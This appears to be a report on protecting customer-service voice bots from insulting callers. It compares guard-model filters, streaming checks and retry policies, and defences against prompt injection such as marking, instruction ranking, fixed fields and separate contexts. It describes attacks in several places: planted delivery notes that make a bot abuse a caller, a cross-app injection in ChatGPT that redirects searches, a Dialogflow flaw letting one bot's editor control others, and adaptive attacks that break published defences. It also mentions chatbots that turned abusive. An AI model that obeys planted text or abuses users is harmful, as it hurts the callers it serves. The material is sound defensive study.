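SentGuard is a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Yu and colleagues compared it with five other guard models and two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on five sets of text conversations. The table averages the results over the five sets.

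| Model | Unsafe replies flagged within two sentences | Safe replies flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% |

The researchers made one of the five sets themselves, using the same method that produced SentGuard's training data. Without that set, SentGuard's figures hardly change, but its lead over WildGuard in detection falls from 10 points to 6.

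The first column does not show what share of insults a caller would be spared. Some unsafe replies start harmlessly and turn harmful only in a later sentence, so a filter that hasn't flagged them by the second sentence may not have missed anything yet. On the researchers' own test set, SentGuard flagged 90 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences and 99.8 percent within six. Neither figure measures whether the filter flags an insulting sentence before the caller hears it, which is what a phone bot needs. The test sets also consist largely of harmful answers to harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how well a filter would catch insults to a polite caller.

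Other guard models judge every token. They can react sooner, but a single word often provides too little context. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that the streaming version of Qwen3Guard tends to overreact to individual words, and *FreoStream* (2026) reports that such guards tend to block sensitive but harmless content. With such a guard, a parcel bot might be unable to tell a customer that her kitchen knives have arrived.

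*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a guard that forecasts whether the rest of a reply will become harmful. On a phone line, that could stop an insult before its first word, though it would presumably also stop some replies that would have stayed harmless. *PGuard* (2026) estimates the risk from the main model's internal activity as it produces each token, so the check needs little extra computing. Flagged text can go to a slower, more thorough guard. *PGuard* requires access to the model's internals, which operators don't have when they rent a commercial voice model.

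### Why speech-to-speech models leave less room

The chain design lets the software hold back text before it becomes sound, but makers of speech-to-speech models compete on how quickly their models start speaking. UA.News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Live with 0.39-second latency* gives Google's own figure of 0.39 seconds for a model announced in December 2026. Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis* reports response times of 0.47 seconds for the larger of two new models from ElevenLabs, which supplied Darth Vader's voice, and 1.14 seconds for one version of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.

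ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, the documentation for its safety checks, says that holding back a reply until the check finishes typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. With a model that answers in 390 milliseconds, that could more than double the wait.

OpenAI's toolkit plays the bot's reply while it checks the transcript. The check runs after every 100 characters, or about 17 words, and again at the end of the reply. OpenAI says that generating the transcript usually takes less time than speaking it, so the check can often cut off a bad reply before the caller hears the worst part. If the transcript appears at 37 words a second, the first check starts after about half a second, when the caller has heard one or two words. If it appeared only at speaking speed, the first check would start after nearly seven seconds.

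The transcript is probably less far ahead of the audio in GPT-Live-1, which listens while it speaks and can change what it is saying at any moment. OpenAI says the model supplies the text of its replies, so developers still have something to check.

A transcript check also fails if the transcript is incomplete. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a June 2026 incident with a shop assistant built on GPT-Realtime-2. While the assistant was listing insurance plans, the transcript stopped at the word "I", but the voice continued for several seconds, offering to cancel a subscription nobody had mentioned and inventing an expiry date. The developer saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing. This is one person's account and the extra words were harmless, but a filter reading that transcript could not have caught an insult in the missing part.

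Rime, which sells voice models to businesses, says its speech-to-speech model Prism writes its text before speaking, so the operator can check every word against its rules. This should restore much of the chain's advantage, although the check still takes time and cannot cover how the model will say the words.

### Hostile delivery of harmless words

"Take all the time you need, madam" can sound kind or contemptuous depending on the delivery. The risk of a contemptuous tone is probably smaller in a chained system, where a separate synthesiser usually reads everything in a fairly steady voice. A speech-to-speech model determines the delivery as well as the words, so only a check on the audio could catch contempt in the voice.

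*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines two detectors. One detects sounds such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice, gunfire or screams. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the words into categories that include harassment. Rules then combine the scores. For example, a rule might block a clip only if the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content are both above set thresholds.

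AudioGuard averaged 87 percent accuracy across seven tests, three of them from the researchers' own benchmark. Gemini 3 averaged 74 percent and GPT-Audio 67 percent. Where a test covered both sound and words, a system had to judge both correctly. These figures do not separate missed harm from false alarms, so an operator could not use them to predict how many calls the filter would wrongly interrupt.

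AudioGuard takes 1.4 seconds per clip, which is too slow to check the first sentence of a reply. In a chain, it could check later sentences while the first one plays, as long as the synthesiser produces their audio early enough.

Kang and colleagues' system detects harassment from the transcript, and the sound cues they describe don't include a hostile tone, so it would probably let the contemptuous sentence through. Someone could train a detector on tone, but listeners often disagree about sarcasm, and a voice that seems curt to one caller may seem efficient to another. Until such detectors exist, the operator's staff can listen to a sample of recordings.

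### What commercial services offer

Operators using ElevenLabs have to choose between avoiding delay and blocking bad replies before the caller hears them, although the company promises both in its overview. In blocking mode, the caller waits while each reply is checked. In streaming mode, which ElevenLabs recommends for voice, the bot starts talking at once, and the company says a small amount of audio, often under 500 milliseconds, can get out before the check ends the call.

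Half a second of speech is about one word, which can be the insult itself. The caller might hear that her parcel is at the depot, followed by "you", and then the line goes dead. She may well guess the missing word, or assume that the bot hung up on her. NVIDIA similarly warns about its text-filtering software that if text streams out before the check finishes, the user may already have received the objectionable part, and the developer has to deal with the consequences.

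ElevenLabs supplies a content check whose examples include political, sexual and violent material. To catch insults, an operator can write a rule in plain language, such as "block any reply that insults, mocks or threatens the caller", and a small language model applies it to every reply. According to an undated ElevenLabs page, the ready-made checks are off by default.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks in ChatGPT's voice mode that run on both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support on the screen or, in riskier cases, end the conversation. Like Google, OpenAI does not say how often its checks miss harmful speech or interrupt harmless speech.

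The card does report safety scores for the models' replies. GPT-Live-1 scored 1.00 on artificial prompts about hate, up from 0.87 for the previous voice model, and 0.96 on recordings of real users talking about self-harm, up from 0.89. OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly or were likely to, so the scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The tests also focus on replies to difficult users, and no category covers the model insulting a polite user.

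### Why most stops would be mistakes

Suppose the parcel company handles a million calls with 20 replies each, and one reply in 100,000 is abusive. That makes 20 million replies, 200 of them abusive. A filter that detects 95 percent of abusive replies will stop 190 and let 10 through. If it also wrongly stops 0.1 percent of harmless replies, it will block about 20,000 of them, affecting roughly 2 percent of calls. Fewer than one in 100 of the replies it stops will actually be abusive.

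In general, the share of stops that are correct is

share correct = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the rate of abusive replies, d is the share of those that the filter detects, and f is the share of harmless replies that it stops. Because r is so small, f affects this share far more than d does. Raising detection from 95 to 100 percent would save 10 more callers from abuse, while halving the false alarms would spare 10,000 callers an interruption.

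If someone poisons the context and one reply in 1,000 becomes abusive, the same filter stops 19,000 abusive replies and about 20,000 harmless ones, while 1,000 abusive replies still get through. Nearly half of the stopped replies are then abusive. The total number of stops almost doubles, so the operator should investigate a sudden rise, even though most stops on a normal day are false alarms.

This example assumes an optimistic false-alarm rate. At SentGuard's average of 7.4 percent, the filter would wrongly stop about 1.5 million replies. The rate on a real parcel line should be much lower than that, because the tests contain many sensitive subjects, and one set, XSTest, includes harmless cases designed to cause false alarms. A company can measure its own rate by running the filter on past calls and having staff review what it flags.

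The detection rate may be optimistic too, because the calculation assumes the filter misses replies at random. Someone who wants to hurt a caller will look for wording the filter misses, as some Fortnite players did with Darth Vader.

A second, more careful check on flagged replies could remove most of the false alarms. If it cleared 95 percent of the false alarms and confirmed 98 percent of the abusive replies the first check caught, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and the company would still block 186 of the 200 abusive replies. The second check would delay only flagged replies. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

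### What should happen after a stop

Wrongly stopping the bot 20,000 times may be justified to prevent 190 insults if each wrong stop only delays the caller by a few seconds, but it is harder to justify if each one hangs up on a customer.

The mildest option is to replace the blocked reply with a neutral sentence and continue, as Retell AI, another voice-bot platform, does. By default, ElevenLabs' retry option has the bot say that it can't answer that question, which would sound like a rebuke to a caller who only asked where her parcel is. "Sorry, something went wrong at our end" is better.

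A neutral sentence leaves the hostile text in the context, so the next reply may be abusive as well. In blocking mode, ElevenLabs can have the model try again up to three times before the call ends. Suppose a planted note makes every attempt abusive, and the filter independently misses 5 percent of them. The chance that at least one of the four attempts gets through is

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%

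With no retries it would be 5 percent, so retrying from the same context almost quadruples the risk.

A retry can make the context worse. ElevenLabs removes the blocked reply from the conversation, but two of its four sample instructions for the next attempt quote that reply, which puts the insult back in the context. Vaid's experiments with rejected cheats suggest that the model may copy the insult even if it is marked as unacceptable. An operator should describe the problem without repeating the words.

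Starting again from a fresh context is safer if it contains only the system prompt, the caller's last question and details such as the tracking number. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers delete turns from a conversation, but they cannot currently edit the record of the tools the bot has used. A delivery note that arrived through a tool may therefore remain until the software opens a new session. Handing the call to a second bot within the same session doesn't help, because that bot automatically gets the conversation history. Even in a new session, the bot could fetch the note again, so the software should withhold the delivery record's free text until someone has read it. With a fresh context, the caller may have to repeat herself.

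A person should take over after a second stop in the same call, or after a single stop for a threat or a message encouraging self-harm. ElevenLabs' sample instruction for this has the model transfer the call, so the transfer depends on the same model that just produced the stopped message. Ordinary software should make the transfer instead, and show the employee what the caller heard. Sending every stopped call to a person would mean about 20,000 transfers in the example, or nearly 1,700 hours of work at five minutes each, so most companies will want to try a fresh context first.

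Ending the call is usually the worst choice for an innocent caller, yet it is the default at ElevenLabs and the only option in its streaming mode. If the woman calls back, the bot will fetch the same delivery note and the filter may cut her off again, which would let the man who wrote the note stop her from getting any help.

Whichever option the operator chooses, it should keep the blocked reply and the full context for its staff, somewhere the bot cannot read them.

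### Treating the symptom

A filter can block an insult, but it does not remove the hostile note in the parcel record or the false entry in the customer's file that led to it. An operator with a good filter may also be slower to look for the cause.

But a filter can also catch abusive replies whose cause nobody foresaw. xAI tested each new model before connecting it to X, but a later change in other software made Grok abusive. DPD blamed its chatbot's swearing on an update. In both cases, a filter on the finished text could have stopped many of the replies before anyone knew the cause, while a defence against planted documents would not have helped.

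The more serious weakness is that a filter for abuse lets polite falsehoods through, such as a gently worded version of the false diagnosis in the calendar attack. A guard model trained to recognise dangerous advice would probably stop a bot from telling a child to touch a live plug, because the danger is clear from the words. But "We have sent your parcel back, so there is no need to wait in" is harmful only if it is untrue, and a guard model given only the question and the reply has no way to check whether it is true.

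Checking the bot's speech can also miss wrong actions, because a bot can follow a false routing note while speaking politely. Li and colleagues recommend combining access limits with enforcement of company policy and monitoring of the agent's actions.

Before the bot speaks, software can compare the facts in its reply with the company's records. For example, it can check a delivery date against the tracking system. This works for dates, addresses and amounts of money, but not if someone has planted a falsehood in the record itself.

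## Keeping untrusted text apart from the bot's instructions

Context isolation limits which text can reach the model and how that text can influence it, whereas an output filter acts after hostile text has influenced the reply. Isolation measures range from putting markers around a delivery note to never showing the note to the model that speaks. Most experiments on these measures counted stolen data or unauthorised actions, so they are better evidence of whether a model obeys planted instructions than of whether it becomes abusive.

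### Marking text as data

The simplest measure, which needs no retraining or second model, is to mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data. Hines and colleagues introduced this in 2024 as spotlighting. In the version that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the software puts double angle brackets around whatever a tool returns, such as a parcel record, and a line in the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between the brackets.

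Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tried a similar method on agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Labels showing where each piece of text came from cut the share of successful attacks from 58 to 26 percent. The researchers had chosen tasks on which undefended models did badly, so both figures are higher than usual. The labels also reduced task completion, by 18 points for Gemma-3-12B and 4 points for GPT-4o-mini.

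*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) found smaller benefits on all three models it tested. The table compares marking with a stricter method that parses each tool's result for the data the agent needs and adds a separate check. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: marking | Attacks: parsing | Tasks done: no defence | Tasks done: marking | Tasks done: parsing |
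|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 0.5% | 62% | 70% | 48% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 22% | 13% | 0% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| qwen3-32b | 30% | 25% | 0.1% | 84% | 80% | 45% |

Marking cost little here and achieved little. Parsing nearly stopped the attacks, but qwen3-32b then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

All of these tests used fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that fixed attacks beat spotlighting as little as 1 percent of the time, but a program that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that marking works against obvious commands but doesn't help the model when hostile text reads like the rest of the document. A sender could also type the closing brackets into the delivery note, as the calendar attack did with a false marker, so the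 software has to remove them first.

Even perfect marking would only stop the bot from obeying the note. The insult would still be in the context, where the bot could read it out or imitate it.

### Training models to rank their instructions

The ranking of roles that model makers train into their models goes back to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. The proposal ranked the system prompt first, then the user, then the output of tools. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system and the user.

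Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the policy as a set of acceptable replies that shrinks as the model takes each source into account, starting with the highest:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise B_i = B_(i−1)

B_(i−1) is the set of replies that the higher-ranked sources allow. C_i is the set that satisfies the next source's instructions, and ∩ means the replies in both sets. Suppose the parcel company's system prompt requires courtesy, the caller asks for Spanish, and the delivery note tells the bot to insult her. Some replies are both courteous and in Spanish, so the bot follows both instructions. None of those replies is an insult, so the bot ignores the note.

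Under the policy, the bot ignores an instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-priority one. A note in a record telling the bot to ask the caller whether she has told her husband about the parcel doesn't conflict with instructions to be courteous or speak Spanish, so the bot may obey it. The system prompt should therefore forbid following any instruction in a record, however harmless it looks.

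To train a model to follow this policy, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5-Mini simple rules that a program could check, such as "do not swear". A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rules, and revised them based on the results. The researchers rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the rules. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that it could not succeed by refusing everything.

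The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model. Testers succeeded on 36 percent of tasks against the original model and 12 percent against the retrained one, or 7 percent when the retrained model also checked its own replies. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5 to 0.4 percent, and to 0.2 percent with the check. The quality of the model's replies fell slightly. They beat those of an older OpenAI model 66 percent of the time, down from 71 percent, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the harmless requests would have reduced quality more, because a separate helpfulness score then dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

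Ranking instructions gives good results, but there are reasons not to rely on it alone. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to lower-ranked requests. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five ranks and that it is unclear whether they can handle more. A parcel company might want its voice bot to rank head office, the depot, the caller, the courier and the sender separately, which would take five ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five ranks, though such training can make a model refuse harmless requests.

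Newer models are not always better at resisting planted instructions either. In the full set of tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 13 percent for the later GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate step in the user's task and carried out both the instructions and the task.

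Ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training gives text with a privileged label more influence, whoever wrote it. If the parcel company's software pastes the sender's delivery note into the system prompt, the training gives that note more influence over the bot.

### Passing on only fixed fields

A stronger measure is to keep the note away from the model that talks to the customer. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic design in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes it as two models, one with tools and one without, where only the one without tools processes untrusted text.

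The untrusted text can still do harm if the second model passes it on in its own words. Google's calendar agent failed this way by returning event titles as free text. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) therefore let the second model return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list.

Suppose the man with a grudge writes a delivery note asking the company to leave the parcel with a neighbour on Friday. He adds that the recipient is a thief and that the bot should tell her so. A reading model, which never talks to customers, receives the note and fills in two fields.

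| Field | Values the company allows | Value from this note |
|---|---|---|
| Status code | No request, leave with neighbour, leave in safe place, hold at depot, phone first, ask staff | Leave with neighbour |
| Date | None, or one of the next 14 days | Friday |

Ordinary software rejects anything that isn't on the lists, then gives the two values to the speaking model. The bot tells the woman that the sender has asked for the parcel to go to a neighbour on Friday. It can't repeat, obey or imitate the insult, because the insult never enters its context.

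The reading model may still follow the sender's instructions, but he can only influence which values it returns. There are 6 × 15 = 90 combinations, so the most information he can pass to the speaking model is

log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 bits

Answering a yes-or-no question takes only one bit. *L3M* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) use the same calculation for choices from a fixed list. *L3M* adds that the limit holds only if the reading model's timing and failures reveal nothing more.

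The company has to choose the values carefully. If one of the codes were "suspected fraud", the sender could make the bot treat the woman as a suspect even though none of the sender's text reaches the bot. A number field without limits could hold a stranger's phone number, which the bot might read out as the company's own.

Jacob and colleagues tested three agents with and without this protection.

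| Agent | Tasks done: unprotected | Tasks done: protected | Attacks: unprotected | Attacks: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent needed only two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review instead of its text. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, since a description of a bug contains details that codes and line numbers leave out. Tracking a parcel is much closer to arranging a meeting than to fixing a bug, so a parcel bot should lose little. But choosing the fields takes work, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find suitable ones for the bugs.

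In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) made the method more flexible for agents that use websites. Their software hides the parts of a page that outsiders can write. The agent can ask a second model any question about a hidden part, but has to specify the type of answer, such as a date or a number. On ten test websites, including one for customer support, agents completed about as many tasks as before, while the typical cost rose by between 5 and 84 percent. In a separate test, none of the attacks succeeded.

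The protection depends on knowing which parts outsiders can write. When Nikolić and colleagues had a model identify these parts from a page's structure, it found every untrusted kind of element on Reddit but missed 8.5 percent of them on GitLab, a site for software projects. A parcel company should find this easier, because its own staff designed the record and can list the fields that senders, couriers and neighbours fill in.

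Fixed fields do not prevent false values. The sender could make the reading model choose "hold at depot", and the woman would wait at home for nothing, even though the bot was polite. Software can reduce this risk by checking the values against the tracking system and never letting a note change a delivery without the recipient's agreement.

### A message that has to be read aloud

Suppose a neighbour has taken in the parcel and left a message: "It's in the shed behind the blue bins, but mind the step, it's loose." The company could add a code for "in shed", but no reasonable list would include the loose step. Nikolić and colleagues ran into the same limit on GitLab, where their agents could not answer questions such as what new feature someone was requesting. They allowed free text if the user approved it first. On a phone line, the woman would have to hear the message to approve it, so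 an employee would have to approve it instead.

The company can still protect the speaking model by giving it a placeholder in place of the message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes how a model can use a placeholder without seeing the text it stands for. The bot would write "Your neighbour left this message:" followed by the placeholder, and the software would insert the neighbour's words just before speech synthesis. The message then could not give the bot instructions or change its tone.

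But if the message is abusive, the woman hears the abuse. The only remaining protection is to check the message itself, with a filter, a person or both. The bot can also say who wrote the message, so she at least knows the company isn't insulting her, and ask whether she wants to hear it.

The method also makes conversation harder. If she asks which bins the neighbour means, the speaking model cannot answer, because it has only the placeholder and not the message. The software must keep the placeholder in the conversation history, or the neighbour's words will enter the context on the next turn. A speech-to-speech model has no separate synthesis stage, so the company would need another voice to read the message.

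### A separate context for each customer

The measures so far limit what untrusted text can do during one call. Giving each customer a separate context and memory prevents that text from reaching other customers. Software outside the model should verify the caller's identity and then choose which history and notes to load, because a model that can search everyone's notes could bring up the wrong ones.

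Stored notes need separation too. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory in which every entry has a trust label. If the system summarises untrusted text, the summary stays untrusted, and the main agent receives only a reference to it. Checks made when the bot saves a note miss many entries that cause harm later, so this design does not rely on them.

Separate contexts clearly limit how many people one hostile entry can reach, but nobody appears to have measured how much they reduce abuse on a customer line. They also prevent the bot from learning from one customer how to help another, unless staff review the lesson and add it to the help pages.

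Keeping customers' data separate doesn't protect the woman from the delivery note either, because the note is part of her own parcel's record and so belongs in her context. The company needs fixed fields for the note as well as a separate memory for her.

### Two failures of separation in 2026

Separate contexts offer little protection if the bots share software that someone can change. The security firm Varonis found such a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service for building text and voice bots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that developers can add their own code to a bot's conversations. Google ran this code in one environment shared by all the bots that used the feature in a customer's project.

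Someone with permission to edit one bot could alter that shared environment and so affect the other bots. The attacker could read conversations and make a bot say any sentence, as if the model had written it. Varonis described using this to ask customers for their passwords, but the same method would have worked for insults. The attacker could then restore the edited bot's settings, and Google's logs would not show the change to the shared environment.

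Callers could not exploit this flaw because it required access as an employee or contractor, or a stolen account. Varonis reported it in November 2025, and Google released a first update in April 2026 and a complete fix in June. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, Google knew of no customers whose systems had been compromised. A parcel company with a similar service should still keep its test bot and customer line in separate projects, since more people usually have permission to edit a test bot.

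ChatGPT's apps never had this kind of separation. OpenAI lets other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT, and the number of apps grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share one context. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) built a malicious sightseeing app and a legitimate hotel app. The sightseeing app gave the user real suggestions for Tokyo, but it also added hidden text to the conversation so that ChatGPT would search in Osaka when the user later asked for a hotel. The hotel app then received the wrong city and returned the wrong hotels.

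The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models the researchers tested, up to GPT-5.5, although one needed different wording. They did not publish success rates. They also found undocumented settings that let an app give its message the authority of a system prompt and hide it from the user. With those settings, ranking messages by authority helped the attacker, because the platform itself had mislabeled the text.

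The researchers reported this to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI classified it as outside the scope of its reward programme, and the settings were still available in May. None of the published apps the researchers could analyse used these settings. They tested only their own apps, which they never published, and a real attacker would have to get an app through OpenAI's review.

The attack changed a search rather than how the bot spoke, but a phone bot that connects to a payment firm, a loyalty scheme and a courier could have the same weakness if text from all three enters one context. The bot might repeat an insult planted through the loyalty scheme when a caller asks about a payment, and the caller would probably blame the wrong company.

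### Whether better training can be enough

Researchers disagree about how much of this separation will be necessary as models improve. Guo and colleagues make a good case for training models to resist attacks. Their model resisted attacks even when the kind of attack or the task was not in its training, and they expect further gains from training an attacker and a defender against each other. They also found that most added safeguards, such as repeating the instructions, helped the original model but did little for the retrained one, and sometimes made it worse. Training also covers free text that fixed fields cannot handle, including the neighbour's message.

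Nikolić and colleagues, who favour system design, assume that an attacker can fully control any model that reads hostile text, and design the system so that this doesn't matter. Some evidence supports their caution. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke 12 published defences, three of which relied on training. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although the defences' creators had mostly reported rates near zero. Nguyen and colleagues also cite *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public competition where people beat all 13 models, with more than 8,000 successful attacks.

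*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that if a marking is reversible, some possible model could react to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the original. Whether the marking is safe therefore depends on how the particular model behaves, which the paper's formal method cannot check. A fixed list of values doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, because ordinary software rejects anything not on the list.

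Much of the disagreement is about whether a small failure rate is acceptable. Guo and colleagues' testers succeeded on 0.4 percent of attempts against the retrained model. If that rate applied to delivery notes and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 notes would have about a one in three chance of success. He could test them on parcels addressed to himself before sending one to the woman. Most people with a grudge would give up much sooner, and the paid testers had a bounty to share, usually $510 per task. But the researchers also trained a model to attack theirs, and the attacking model's success rate kept rising during training.

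The guarantees from system design are limited. The one from Jacob and colleagues does not cover deception, and the one from Nikolić and colleagues holds only if every untrusted part of a page is labeled correctly. The Dialogflow flaw shows that the surrounding software can fail too. Wang, Jha and Lin want each app to have its own context, but they concede that no known method makes passing free text between contexts completely safe.

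A parcel line's bot should rely first on system design, because nearly everything it needs from a stranger's note fits into a few fields. A general assistant or a talking toy works mostly with free text, so it has to rely much more on training.

### Finding the cause of an abusive reply

Even with these protections, a bot may abuse someone. To find out which text caused it, the operator needs a log of every part of the context, in order, with its exact wording, source and time of entry. The log should also record the model and software versions, the settings, and what the caller heard. Wang, Jha and Lin recommend labelling every context entry with its source, which would also make this investigation easier.

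The operator can then replay the call up to the abusive reply, with no connection to customers or live systems. The operator runs the full context many times, then runs it equally often with each part removed in turn. Nguyen and colleagues likewise ran each task with and without the planted text. For the parcel bot, 100 runs of each version might give these invented results.

| Context in the replay | Abusive replies in 100 runs |
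|---|---|
| Everything | 31 |
| Without the help-page passages | 33 |
| Without the stored memory | 29 |
| Without the caller's earlier swearing | 14 |
| Without the delivery note | 2 |

The delivery note is clearly the main cause, and the caller's swearing seems to have strengthened its effect. With 100 runs of each version, a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be chance, so the small differences for the help pages and the memory are not evidence of an effect.

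A single polite replay is weak evidence that a context can't produce abuse, because the same context can produce a different reply each time. For this reason, Jacob and colleagues ran their shopping tests five times and counted an attack as successful only if it worked at least three times. If the full context produces abuse once in 1,000 replies, the operator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

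An operator with access to the model's probabilities can save many of these runs. It takes the abusive reply y that the caller heard and calculates how much more likely each part of the context c made it:

influence of a part = ln p(y | c) − ln p(y | c without that part)

A result of 3 means the part made this exact reply about 20 times more likely. Commercial voice services often don't provide these probabilities, so most operators will have to count replies.

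Removing one part of the context at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If the bot has saved the insult from the delivery note to its memory, deleting either copy leaves the other, so neither may seem to matter. The operator should therefore also start with a clean context and add one suspicious part at a time. Replacing a part with an ordinary example is better than deleting it, because a bot with no delivery note may behave differently for unrelated reasons.

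The replay should use the same software as the live line, not just the same model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own test software and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools, where only 22 percent worked. Some of that drop may be chance, because they chose attacks that had already succeeded once, but the change in software probably explains much of it.

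If thousands of replays never produce the abusive reply, the cause may be outside the recorded context. It could be an old script, as with Woolworths' Olive, or a human contractor, as in the call from Meta's Muse. It could also be altered software of the kind Varonis demonstrated. The log would then contain a sentence that the model never wrote.
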